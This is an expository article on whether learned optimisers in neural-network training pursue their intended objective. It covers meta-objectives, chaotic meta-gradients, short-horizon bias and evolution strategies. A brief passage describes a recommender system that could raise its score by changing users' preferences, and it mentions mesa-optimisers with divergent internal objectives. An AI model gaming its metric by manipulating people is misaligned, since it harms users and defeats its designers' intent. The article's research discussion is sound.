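# Whether learned optimisers in AI training reliably pursue their intended objective

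## What is a learned optimiser, and what is it meant to achieve?

A learned optimiser is a rule for training neural networks that is itself the product of training. A neural network has parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training changes those numbers in many small steps to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The optimiser is the rule for making each step. People have nearly always written that rule by hand, and hand-designed optimisers are still the dominant choice in practice, as Huang, Thérien and colleagues acknowledge in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026).

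Researchers create a learned optimiser with a second, slower training process, which repeatedly runs the optimiser on many practice problems, scores the results and adjusts the optimiser. They hope it will train models faster than Adam, the standard hand-written optimiser, or to a better result, and that engineers can reuse it for later models. Pretraining a large language model is expensive enough that even a modest saving would matter. But the slower process improves a score on practice problems, while the designers want the optimiser to work well on problems they have not tried yet.

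### From a hand-written rule to a learned one

The simplest optimiser is gradient descent. Write θ for the parameters of the model and gₜ for the gradient at step t, which gives, for each parameter, how steeply the loss rises as that parameter grows. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way downhill:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α gₜ

The number α is the learning rate. With this rule the size of the step depends on the size of the gradient, which can vary enormously from one parameter to the next. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, dealt with that by keeping two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

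mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

Both averages start at zero, which drags their early values down, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ to undo the bias. It then takes the step

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

where the hats mark the corrected averages and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The suggested defaults are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. On the very first step the corrected averages are just g and g², so their ratio is plus or minus one, and the parameter moves by about 0.001 whether its gradient is 0.02 or 20. Gradient descent with the same α would move it by 0.00002 in one case and by 0.02 in the other.

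Kingma and Ba had good reasons for each piece of this formula, but nothing in their argument implies that no better map from gradients to steps exists. A learned optimiser keeps the overall shape of the update and puts a small neural network where the formula was:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − u(xₜ; λ)

Here xₜ is a list of facts about one parameter at step t, u is the small network, and λ is that network's weights, called meta-parameters to distinguish them from the parameters θ of the model being trained. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2019), the network's inputs are the gradient, the parameter's current value, running averages of the gradient over several time scales, and a representation of the step count. The network outputs a direction and the logarithm of a step size, and the update is the direction multiplied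 by the step size. This network has roughly 1,000 meta-parameters.

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers*, reduced the number of meta-parameters to 197, with 39 inputs to the network. Eleven of the inputs are tanh(t/c), where t is the step count and c ranges from 1 to 100,000, so the rule can act differently early and late in a run. The same tiny network computes the update for each parameter separately, so a model with a billion parameters needs a billion evaluations of the network at each step but no extra meta-parameters.

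### The two-level problem

Finding good values for λ means solving one optimisation problem wrapped around another. The inner loop is an ordinary training run. It starts from a task τ, which consists of a model with its starting parameters, a source of data and a loss ℓ, and applies the update rule T times. The outer loop compares the results of such runs and changes λ. In symbols, the outer loop looks for the λ that minimises

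F(λ) = E_τ [ (1/T) Σₜ ℓ(θₜ; τ) ], with θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − u(xₜ; λ) for t = 1, …, T

where E_τ is the average over tasks. F is the meta-objective, the score that the outer loop exists to improve, and the T inner steps that it covers are the unroll. The two levels hang together because every θₜ depends on λ: change the rule, and the whole path of the run changes with it.

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) uses a common formulation of the same problem, in which the inner level is a full minimisation and the outer level scores the minimiser θ*(λ). This simplifies what happens in practice, where the inner loop stops after T steps, whether or not it has reached a minimum, and the outer loop scores λ on the result.

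The average training loss over the run is only one possible score. In their 2022 paper, Metz and colleagues list the usual alternatives as the average validation loss (the loss on data kept out of training) and either kind of loss at the final step alone. The choice is often made partly for convenience. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) first defined a good optimiser by the loss at the end of the run. They then switched to the sum of the losses over all steps, because a score that counts only the last step gives their outer loop very little to learn from. They acknowledge that the switch changes the objective.

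The intended objective is what the designers want from the optimiser, for instance that it should train any reasonable model quickly, to a good final result, with little tuning. The meta-objective is the formula they wrote down, which may capture only part of that intention.

In this set-up, u does not have to be a neural network. If λ is a handful of settings, such as Adam's α and β₁, the outer loop is ordinary hyperparameter search, which means trying some values and keeping the best. Metz and colleagues see "no formal difference" between that and training a learned optimiser. The practical difference is the number of meta-parameters, because trying values at random works poorly once there are hundreds of them.

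In population-based training, many models train side by side and the outer loop copies the better ones over the worse, so it selects among the parameters θ as well as the settings. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses this method in its experiments. And λ can be program text, as in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025), where a language model proposed new training code based on how its earlier proposals had scored. The language model did well in these experiments, provided the search began from a good existing algorithm. Such searches typically evaluate tens of candidates, whereas one run of the evolutionary search that produced Lion, an optimiser written as a readable formula, evaluated 30,000.

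The term "learned optimiser" is easily confused with two others. In a training run spread over distant groups of machines, the "outer optimiser" is the rule, usually hand-written, that periodically merges the groups' separate progress. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that itself searches among options by some internal objective, which may differ from the objective it was trained on. People deliberately put a learned optimiser into the training loop to do the optimising, whereas a mesa-optimiser would arise inside a model trained for some other job.

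### Early history

The idea is older than deep learning. Andrychowicz and colleagues trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work between 1987 and 1993 on networks that can modify their own weights. That scheme is very general, but its learning rules proved hard to train. In 1990, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed learning simple parametric update rules without backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients. By 2001, two groups had fed the gradients of one network into a second network that did the learning, and trained both together.

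The 2016 paper scaled up this last arrangement. Its optimiser was an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory, which had two layers of 20 units and worked on each parameter separately. The main test was to train a network with a single hidden layer of 20 units to classify handwritten digits in 100 steps. The learned rule beat Adam and three other standard optimisers, even though the researchers had tuned the learning rates of all four. It stayed ahead over 200 steps, and when the researchers doubled the width of the digit network or gave it a second layer. However, it stopped working when they replaced the sigmoid function in the digit network's units with the ReLU, another common choice.

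They had also given a theoretical reason to expect some limits. David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorems show that in combinatorial optimisation, no algorithm beats random search on average over all problems. To do better on some problems, an optimiser has to exploit structure that other problems lack. The 2016 rule had evidently learned to exploit some structure of sigmoid networks.

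Researchers have since worked on longer training runs, update rules that need less computation, and wider collections of training tasks. In 2019 Metz and colleagues trained their small network on inner runs of 10,000 steps, and it beat tuned hand-written optimisers in wall-clock time on the kind of problem it was trained on. To their knowledge, no earlier learned optimiser had even matched hand-written ones by that measure. The largest effort, VeLO, used about 4,000 months of computing on Google's TPU chips, but Rezk and colleagues did not find the promised speed-ups when they tested it independently.

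### Three claims in one phrase

A learned optimiser reliably pursues its intended objective if the outer loop improves the meta-objective, the improvement carries over to new tasks and larger models, and the meta-objective matches what the designers intended. Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

An engineer might take a rule that was trained in the outer loop to lower the training loss of small image classifiers after 1,000 steps, and use it to pretrain a language model. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) did something similar in *Celo2*. They trained a rule on four image-classification tasks, using 8-by-8-pixel images and runs of 100 to 2,000 steps, and scored it on average loss. The outer training took 4.5 GPU-hours. They then used the rule to pretrain a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times the size of any model in the training tasks.

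The engineer can check whether the outer loop improved the meta-objective using only the image classifiers, by running the rule on them for 1,000 steps and comparing the loss with what a tuned Adam reaches. This check is necessary because an outer loop can make its own score worse. In one experiment, Metz and colleagues had an outer loop adjust only Adam's learning rate on a small digit classifier, starting close to the best value. An outer loop that learned from short stretches of the run moved the learning rate away from that value, and the loss went up.

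F(λ) does not measure whether the optimiser carries over to new tasks, because it contains no term for language, billion-parameter models or the hundred-thousandth training step. As Rezk and colleagues point out, the outer loop has already found good solutions to its practice tasks by the time it finishes, so the cost of training the optimiser can be recovered only on new ones.

Learned optimisers trained on the same practice tasks can perform very differently on a larger one. Huang and colleagues trained the 2022 design of Metz and colleagues on four kinds of tiny image task, then used it to train a full-size image model, ViT-B/16. The model reached 32% accuracy, against 74% with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. It reached 76% with the Celo2 rule, which had the same practice tasks but a different architecture that fixes the overall scale of each update. Learned optimisers can also work on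 runs much longer than those they were trained on. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes a rule that was trained on runs of 160 steps and then worked on unfamiliar language tasks for 100,000 steps.

Successes of this kind involve some human help, though. Moudgil and colleagues deliberately left the step size out of what their rule learns, so only its way of choosing a step's direction carried over to new tasks. They set the size themselves by trying a range of learning rates on each new task and keeping the best, which fell from 0.000464 for a language model of 30 million parameters to 0.00002 for one of 1.3 billion, a factor of about 23. They also used ordinary Adam to update the embeddings, the tables that turn words into numbers. With this help, the rule stayed stable on the largest model and, by their account, did better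 than a tuned AdamW.

Even if everything carries over perfectly, the engineer has a rule that is very good at lowering the training loss of language models in their first 1,000 steps. But she wanted a model that does well on text outside its training set, after a run that may last a hundred times as long.

The gap between the two can be harmless, but it can also affect results. Moudgil and colleagues scored their rule on average loss and still got strong final losses. On ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, Huang and colleagues found that learned optimisers tended to overfit, fitting the training images at the expense of new ones, under the amount of random image distortion that suited AdamW. They needed heavier distortion to reach their best validation accuracy. This is roughly what one would expect from rules whose outer loop measured only the losses along the training run, but the experiment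 does not isolate the cause, and a rule might also overfit because it fits faster.

A mismatch between the metric and the intended objective can be more fundamental than the choice between training and validation loss. Krueger and colleagues describe a recommendation system scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. The system can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing who the users are or what they like so that they are easier to predict. The designers intended only better prediction, but they left that restriction out of the metric because it is hard to write down.

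## Why can the outer loop not simply follow the gradient of its objective?

Even if the meta-objective matches what the designers want, the outer loop still has to find meta-parameters that improve the score. Ordinary training does this by computing the gradient of the score and stepping downhill. Standard software can also compute the gradient of the score with respect to λ, called the meta-gradient, by backpropagating through the whole inner run, because every inner step consists of differentiable operations. In a run of useful length, however, the meta-gradient is often close to zero or extremely large. Engineers can avoid this by differentiating through a much shorter run, but then they are optimising a different score.

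### The product inside a meta-gradient

Write sₜ for everything that the inner loop carries from one step to the next, meaning the model's parameters and any running averages. Each step computes a new state from the old one and the meta-parameters, sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, λ). A small change in λ affects sₜ in two ways. It alters step t itself, and it has already altered the state from which step t begins:

dsₜ/dλ = Jₜ · dsₜ₋₁/dλ + ∂f/∂λ

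Here Jₜ = ∂sₜ/∂sₜ₋₁ is the Jacobian of the step, a matrix that records how each number in the new state responds to each number in the old one. Applying the formula from the first step to the last gives

ds_T/dλ = Σₖ J_T · J_(T−1) ⋯ J_(k+1) · (∂f/∂λ at step k)

So the effect of λ at step k reaches the end of the run only through the product of all the Jacobians in between. For the first step of a 10,000-step run, that is a product of 9,999 matrices. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) traces the behaviour of such products to the eigenvalues of the Jacobians, the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks certain directions. If all of these are below one in size, the product shrinks towards zero. If the largest is typically above one, the product tends to grow exponentially with the number of steps.

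The smallest possible case has one parameter x, the loss ½hx² and plain gradient descent with learning rate η. The number h is the curvature, and the gradient is hx, so every step multiplies x by 1 − ηh. After T steps the loss is ½hx₀²(1 − ηh)^(2T), and its derivative with respect to η is

−T · h² · x₀² · (1 − ηh)^(2T−1)

With T = 100, the last factor is about 10⁻⁶⁰ at ηh = 0.5 and about 6·10¹⁵ in size at ηh = 2.2, where the run diverges. The derivative has the right sign in both cases, since a larger η would help in the first and hurt in the second. But the two derivatives differ by 75 orders of magnitude, so no sensible outer step size works for both.

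A neural network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions. In their 2019 paper, Metz and colleagues show that for a network trained by gradient descent, 1 − ηh becomes the matrix I − ηH, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The most sharply curved direction can therefore make the meta-gradient explode while others contribute almost nothing. Most learned-optimiser work scores the average loss over the run, which helps with vanishing meta-gradients because the early terms of the average contain only short products, but does not help with exploding ones.

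### Correct gradients that do not help

In the one-parameter example the score is a smooth function of η, but it may not be smooth when the loss has more than one valley. Metz and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with the loss (w − 4)(w − 3)w², which has one valley at w = 0 and a deeper one near w = 3.5. They start gradient descent with momentum at w = −1.2 and treat the amount of momentum as the meta-parameter. With low momentum the run settles in the shallow valley. With slightly more it passes through that valley into the deeper one, and with still more it swings back and forth before settling in either. The loss after a few steps varies smoothly with momentum, but after many steps its graph has near-vertical cliffs, where a tiny change in momentum sends the run to the other valley. The derivative is enormous at a cliff, and on the flat stretches between cliffs it gives no information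 about where the deeper valley lies.

The same paper reports a similar result in a small network trained with Adam for 40 steps. The researchers tried 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, a range of about one per cent, and held all randomness fixed. The runs started from the same point but produced drastically different models. These learning rates are nearly 150 times Adam's default, so the experiment shows that such divergence is possible, but not that it is typical.

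In 2021 Metz and colleagues studied the same problem in a learned optimiser. Their optimiser trained a two-layer digit classifier on one fixed batch of data, so nothing in the run was random, and they plotted the average loss as they shifted the optimiser's weights along a straight line. The curve was smooth for short unrolls but jagged in places for longer ones. They chose this line from ten candidates because it showed the problem well, and many random directions gave flat curves. But they warn that optimisation tends to move a system towards its unstable regions, so an outer loop that starts in a stable region may not stay there.

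This sensitivity is a form of chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow into large ones, and it also appears in ordinary training. Sohl-Dickstein, in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024), mapped which hyperparameters let a small network train and which made it diverge. The boundary between them stayed intricate even when magnified more than ten billion times. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) reports similar fractal-like boundaries in decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, in *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), find that even extremely small perturbations early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge from each other, though the effect fades rapidly as training goes on. An outer loop that scores complete runs is exposed to this sensitivity because every run includes the early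 phase.

Averaging over many randomised copies does not solve the problem. In a simulated walking robot, where the mathematics is the same, the 2021 paper found that the averaged score looked smooth, but the variance of the gradient still grew exponentially with the length of the unroll, so the number of copies needed soon becomes impractically large. Clipping, which caps the size of a gradient before it is used, also failed on the robot at every setting the researchers tried.

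Evolution strategies (ES) avoid the product of Jacobians because they estimate a direction by scoring randomly perturbed copies of λ. In 2019 Metz and colleagues compared ES and backpropagated estimates on the same learned optimiser. The variance of the backpropagated estimate was about five orders of magnitude lower than that of the ES estimate early in outer training, but about twenty orders of magnitude higher later. They therefore combined the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance.

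### A shorter unroll is a different objective

Truncation is the older and less computationally demanding remedy. The outer loop can stop the inner run after a few steps and score it there, or let the run continue but backpropagate only within short windows, treating the state at the start of each window as fixed. Both methods remove the long products from the meta-gradient. Those products carried the delayed effects of λ, so the truncated meta-gradient misses the later benefits of choices that hurt performance at first.

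A two-parameter example shows how much that can matter. Let the loss be ½x² + ½·0.01·y², so that x has curvature 1 and y has curvature 0.01. Start at x = 0, y = 10, where the loss is 0.5 and all of it comes from y. Each gradient for x includes random noise with mean zero and variance one, while the gradient for y is exact. The outer loop chooses a single learning rate η for both. After one step the expected loss is

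½η² + ½(1 − 0.01η)²

The first term is the error that noise adds to x, and the second is the error that remains in y. The loss is lowest at a learning rate of η ≈ 0.01, which reduces it from 0.5 to 0.49995. A learning rate of 0.2 would raise it to 0.518, so an outer loop that scores only one step will reject 0.2.

Over 1,000 steps the ranking reverses. Each step multiplies y by 1 − 0.01η, while the variance of x settles at η/(2 − η). With η = 0.01, y falls only from 10 to about 9.05, and the loss is about 0.41. With η = 0.2, y falls to about 1.35 and the loss is about 0.065, most of it from noise in x. Cutting η to 0.02 for the last 100 steps removes most of that noise and lowers the final loss to about 0.019.

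Here the outer loop correctly minimised the loss after one step, but that was not the intended goal. A moderately longer horizon would not solve the problem either. The best constant rate for 100 steps is about 0.44, which would leave a loss of about 0.14 after 1,000 steps, because the noise in x stays large at that rate.

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named the problem in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* and studied a 1,000-dimensional version of this example over 250 steps. They compared a schedule of learning rates and momentum that minimises the final loss with a greedy one that minimises the loss after each next step. The long-horizon schedule finished with a loss of 4.25. The greedy one finished at 63.86, worse than the best constant setting, which reached 42.19. The long-horizon schedule kept its learning rate high for about 50 steps, while the loss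 in the steep directions hardly fell, and then began to lower the rate. The greedy schedule cut the rate almost at once, which reduced the loss in the steep directions but left it nearly unchanged in the flat ones.

The bias occurs only with both noise and unequal curvature, which are normally present when training on random batches of data. Without noise, the best single step in the two-parameter example is η = 100, which lands exactly on the minimum. Wu and colleagues found that the greedy and long-horizon schedules coincided when they removed the noise from their large problem. They also proved that greedy learning rates are optimal for plain gradient descent when curvature and noise are the same in every direction.

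They then fitted a decaying learning rate for a digit classifier over horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The fitted decay exponent differed by more than two orders of magnitude between the shortest and longest horizons. After 20,000 steps, the schedule fitted to 100 steps had a training loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule fitted to 20,000. The gap in classification error was smaller, but the network trained with the 100-step schedule was still badly undertrained. When the researchers instead adapted the learning rate during training, looking five steps ahead, it soon fell to very small values on both digits and small photographs. Using one fixed batch for the whole look-ahead, to remove the noise, produced learning rates so large that training became unstable.

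A learned optimiser can suffer from short-horizon bias even without an explicit learning rate. Wu and colleagues point out that an update rule can contain a decay schedule implicitly, and learned optimisers that receive a step count as input can easily build one. In early experiments, they also noticed that a poor outer optimiser sometimes got stuck at settings that happened to work well. They say that relying on this would be dangerous, because a better outer optimiser would then make the trained models worse. Short horizons are appropriate for some purposes, such as few-shot learning, where the model will take only a few steps.

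The bias remains even when the run is long and only the backpropagation is shortened. In the 2019 experiment by Metz and colleagues, where an outer loop spoiled Adam's learning rate, every run had 10,000 inner steps and only the length of the backpropagation window varied. Very short windows lowered the rate from its initial 0.001, whereas windows of 1,000 or 10,000 steps raised it and reduced the loss. The results differ because gradients from the start of the run point towards a much higher rate, while later ones point towards a slightly lower one. The sum of the gradients from the truncated windows was anti-correlated with the true meta-gradient, so following it moved the rate in the wrong direction. The researchers saw the same bias with six different settings of the outer optimiser. They add that truncated gradients may not be the gradient of any function, in which case the outer loop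 does not reliably improve even a wrong objective.

In the 2021 robot experiment, the number of simulation steps backpropagated through affected what the robot learned, not just how well it learned. Backpropagating through all 400 steps produced no useful behaviour. With short windows, the robot typically learned to lunge a little way in the right direction and stay on its feet. It learned to walk only within a narrow range of window lengths in between.

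### When the inner loop has converged

If the inner loop reaches a fixed point, there is a way to get the meta-gradient without going back through the run. Let x* be the point at which further steps change nothing, let J be the Jacobian of a step there, and let C be the derivative of the step with respect to λ. Then

dx*/dλ = (I − J)⁻¹ C

This is implicit differentiation. If every eigenvalue of J has absolute value below one, (I − J)⁻¹ equals the infinite sum I + J + J² + …, so the formula gives the sum over an infinite unroll. It does not require storing the path, so its memory use does not grow with the number of steps.

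It works very well for some meta-parameters. Suppose the inner loop fits x to a target a with a penalty of strength λ, minimising ½(x − a)² + ½λx². The solution is x* = a/(1 + λ). For gradient descent with learning rate η, J = 1 − η(1 + λ) and C = −ηx*. In the formula, η cancels out and leaves −x*/(1 + λ), which is the derivative of x* with respect to λ.

The cancellation is a problem for learning η. In the earlier example with loss ½hx², every learning rate that converges leads to x* = 0. The derivative of a step with respect to η is −hx*, which is zero there, so implicit differentiation gives a meta-gradient of zero whether η is good or bad. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol et al., 2022) excludes learning rate and momentum from its analysis because neither affects the fixed points of the inner problem. People want learned optimisers largely for their speed,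 which depends on the path to the fixed point and so is not reflected in this meta-gradient.

Network training also tends to violate the convergence assumption. It usually stops before reaching a minimum, random batches keep the parameters moving, and different starting points can lead to different minima. Metz and colleagues (2021) point out that implicit gradients are well defined only when the process converges deterministically to a single fixed point, so they do not resolve the problem of chaos.

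Even where convergence is guaranteed, stopping early can give a misleading meta-gradient. Scieur, Gidel and Bertrand (2022), in *The Curse of Unrolling*, show that on quadratic problems a large step size makes the derivative converge quickly, but possibly only after an arbitrarily long delay. With a smaller step size, the derivative starts converging at once but takes longer. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, extend the analysis beyond quadratics, assuming that each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most ρ < 1. The error of the solution then shrinks like ρᵏ after k steps, but their bound on the error of its derivative includes a term proportional to kρᵏ⁻¹. At ρ = 0.99, that factor climbs from 1 to about 37 around step 100 before falling. The meta-gradient can therefore get worse even as the model steadily improves.

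Their remedy is to leave the early steps out of the derivative, which also saves memory. A warm start, which begins each inner run where the previous one ended, has much the same effect. A truncated derivative is better than a full one here because the target is the derivative at convergence, and the early steps only add error. But a warm start can change the answer. According to *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning* (2023), Vicol and colleagues concluded that warm-starting the inner problem leads to overfitting and information leakage.

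### Longer unrolls and smoother training

Memory limits alone used to justify truncating backpropagation, because it has to revisit every intermediate state of the training run. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that a naive implementation would store terabytes even for a toy digit classifier. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and recreates the rest by rerunning parts of the training deterministically. If it recursively splits a run of T steps into k segments, it stores on the order of k·logₖ(T) states and runs the training 1 + logₖ(T) times, which is four times for T = 1,000 and k = 10. REPLAY computes exact meta-gradients for models with billions of parameters trained for thousands of steps.

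On standard training set-ups, even exact meta-gradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful, much as the theory of unstable products would predict. Engstrom and colleagues therefore looked for smoother training set-ups. They measured whether a second small change to the set-up moves the trained model in the same direction as the first, which takes only three training runs, and chose designs that scored well. For an image classifier, useful changes included widening the network, normalising activations before the nonlinear function instead of after it, and scaling down the final outputs. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly. With smoother training, meta-gradients produced a learning-rate schedule as good as one from grid search, and using them to select training data for an image-and-text model worked much better than earlier methods.

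It is less clear whether this solves the problem for learned optimisers. An engineer choosing data for her own model can make that model smoother, but a learned optimiser has to work on networks that other people designed. If it were trained only on smooth networks, it would again be unclear whether it transfers to others.

The horizon still matters at the scale of language models. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, use meta-gradients to weight each training example. They differentiate through either the whole run or segments of a tenth or a twentieth of it. Segments of only a few steps significantly harmed the results, which they think may explain some earlier failures of the idea. Long segments also let them tune the weights for a score closer to their goal, which was to train a reward model whose ratings of language models' answers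 would rank those models correctly. The rank correlation was 0.541 with no weighting, 0.565 with weights tuned to the usual loss and 0.625 with weights tuned to a smooth stand-in for the correlation. Training the reward model directly on that stand-in gave 0.325.

For learned optimisers, the most common compromise is to lengthen the unroll gradually. In 2019 Metz and colleagues increased it from 50 to 10,000 steps over 5,000 outer updates. When they fixed it at 10 or 100 steps instead, outer training converged poorly, and at 1,000 the results varied widely between random seeds. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) also lengthens the unroll gradually, to stop meta-gradients from exploding or vanishing. Persistent evolution strategies, from *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (2021), remove the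 truncation bias while still updating after partial unrolls, although they estimate the gradient of a smoothed score. Moudgil and colleagues note that full-length ES needs entire training runs for each perturbation before it can make any update. In 2026 Huang and colleagues still describe the training of learned optimisers as biased towards short runs.

The combined estimator and the gradual lengthening let the 2019 optimiser train faster than hand-written rules. How useful that speed was depended on the score the optimiser was trained to minimise. On image tasks with classes unseen in outer training, the version trained to minimise training loss did poorly on test data, while one trained to minimise validation loss reached a lower test loss than a carefully tuned Adam did in the same time.

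## How do gradient-free methods choose a direction, and which objective do they improve?

Evolution strategies (ES) choose a direction without backpropagating through the inner run. They make many slightly altered copies of the meta-parameters, score each one, and move towards the alterations that scored well. On average, this gives the correct uphill direction for the average score of the altered copies. That objective differs from the score of the unaltered meta-parameters, which engineers will use, and the two scores can peak at different meta-parameter values.

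### From scores to a direction

Write θ for the numbers that ES adjusts, which may be the meta-parameters of a learned optimiser or the parameters of a model that ES trains directly. Let d be how many there are, and f(θ) their score, where higher is better (a loss counts with its sign reversed). ES draws ε, a list of d independent random numbers from the standard bell curve, and scores the copy θ + σε. The perturbation scale σ sets how far the copies stray. Averaged over all possible draws, the score is

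J(θ) = E[ f(θ + σε) ]

To see how J changes with θ, write the average as an integral over the perturbed point x = θ + σε:

J(θ) = ∫ f(x) p(x − θ) dx

Here p is the density of the noise, and θ appears nowhere else. Moving θ slides the bell curve and leaves f(x) alone. The derivative of p(x − θ) with respect to θ is p(x − θ) · (x − θ)/σ², and x − θ is just σε, so

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[ ε · f(θ + σε) ]

The formula contains no derivative of f, so f can have jumps. Suppose the score is 0 below some threshold and 1 above it, as when a classifier gets a single example wrong or right. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the gradient gives no direction to move in. But if θ is one σ below the threshold, about 16% of the copies land above it, and J rises toward the threshold with a slope of 0.24/σ.

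In practice the outer loop replaces the expectation with an average over N copies. One update goes as follows:

1. Draw N noise vectors ε₁, …, ε_N.
2. Score each copy, f(θ + σεᵢ).
3. Multiply each noise vector by its copy's score, average the results and divide by σ to get an estimate ĝ.
4. Replace θ by θ + αĝ, where α is the learning rate, and throw the copies away.

This basic version is very noisy. For example, the score f = 100 + 2x − y has gradient (2, −1). If the search starts at (0, 0) with σ = 0.1 and the first draw is ε = (1, 0.5), the copy scores 100.15 and the gradient estimate is (1001.5, 500.75). Almost all of that estimate comes from the constant 100, which has no effect on the true gradient.

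The usual remedy is antithetic sampling, which scores θ + σε and θ − σε as a pair and uses the difference:

ĝ = ε · [ f(θ + σε) − f(θ − σε) ] / 2σ

The two scores are now 100.15 and 99.85, and the estimate is (1.5, 0.75). The second component still has the wrong sign, because a single pair only measures the slope along one random line. A second pair with ε = (0.5, −1.2) gives an estimate of (1.1, −2.64). The average of the two estimates is (1.3, −0.945), which is fairly close to the gradient.

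A Taylor expansion shows what else drops out. With g for the gradient, H for the Hessian and C for the third derivatives,

f(θ ± σε) = f(θ) ± σ g·ε + (σ²/2) εᵀHε ± (σ³/6) C(ε, ε, ε) + …

The constant, the curvature term and all other even-order terms are the same in both copies, so they cancel in the difference. They would also average out over enough unpaired draws, since ε and −ε are equally likely. Pairing therefore leaves the expected direction unchanged but removes the noise these terms add in a finite population.

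*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) uses a recent version of ES for language models that standardises the scores instead. The outer loop makes 30 copies, subtracts the population's mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. It then averages the noise vectors, weighted by these standardised scores. Subtracting the mean removes whatever the copies' scores have in common, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the step size independent of the score's units.

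### The average score of a cloud of copies

When f is quadratic, the difference between J and f is harmless. Averaging the Taylor expansion gives

J(θ) = f(θ) + (σ²/2) tr H

where tr H is the sum of the curvatures along all d parameter axes. The Hessian of a quadratic is the same everywhere, so J is f shifted by a constant. Both have the same gradient and the same best θ.

If f also has third-order terms, this formula still holds exactly, but tr H now varies from place to place and contributes to the gradient:

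∇J(θ) = ∇f(θ) + (σ²/2) ∇ tr H(θ)

ES therefore climbs f but also drifts towards regions where the total curvature is less negative, which means flatter peaks. Since tr H is a sum of d curvatures, the bias can be as large as a constant times σ²d. For example, if the score includes the term ½x₁(x₁² + … + x_d²), that term adds nothing to the true gradient at the origin, but it adds σ²(d + 2)/2 to the slope ES follows along x₁. At σ = 0.01, that is about 0.005 for a hundred parameters and about 50 for a million.

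Because J favours flatness, a larger σ can change which of its peaks is highest. For example, a score that depends on one parameter might have two well-separated bell-shaped peaks, one with height 1 and width 0.1 and the other with height 0.6 and width 1. Smoothing multiplies the height of a peak of width w by w/√(w² + σ²). At σ = 0.05, the narrow peak of J has a height of 0.89 and the broad one 0.60. At σ = 0.3, the heights are 0.32 and 0.57. The broad peak is higher once σ exceeds about 0.135, and the θ that maximises J then has a score of only 0.6, although a score of 1 is available.

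*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) showed on two-dimensional landscapes that ES can settle on a point that scores badly if the perturbed copies around it score well on average. One landscape is a hill whose top has been cut away to a score of zero. With σ = 0.16, ES settled in the middle of the hole, which had the lowest possible score, because most of the copies landed on the high ring around it. With σ = 0.002, ES stopped at the edge of the hole, much as gradient ascent did. On a ridge that narrows as it rises, ES with σ = 0.12 got stuck partway up because too many copies fell off the sides, whereas gradient ascent followed the ridge to its end.

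But a large σ can also help. On a slope interrupted by small peaks, ES with σ = 0.16 passed over all of them and reached the highest region. With σ = 0.048 it moved from peak to peak and got stuck on the last, and with σ = 0.002 it got stuck on the first. Smoothing therefore suits the jagged outer objectives of learned optimisers. In 2019 Metz and colleagues deliberately trained their optimiser on the smoothed objective J, combining two estimates of ∇J and keeping σ at 0.1 throughout.

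Lehman and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a network of about 167,000 weights that makes a simulated humanoid walk. They compared ES with a genetic algorithm, which breeds from the best-scoring mutants, and with TRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses gradients. All three methods produced walkers that scored about 6,000. The researchers took ten networks from each method, perturbed each network 1,000 times with σ = 0.02, and compared the median score of the perturbed copies with the original's score. The ES networks kept significantly more of their performance than networks from the other two methods.

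ES had trained with noise of exactly that size, which gives it an advantage in this test. However, the genetic algorithm's networks were also less robust when the researchers perturbed them with the much smaller noise used to train them. Earlier researchers had chosen σ = 0.02 for performance, not to make the walkers robust.

The value of this robustness depends on what the designers want. Lehman and colleagues speculate that a network that tolerates changes to its weights might also tolerate other disturbances, such as noise in its surroundings, but leave the question open. For a learned optimiser, robustness to new tasks matters most, but J measures robustness to changes in the meta-parameters.

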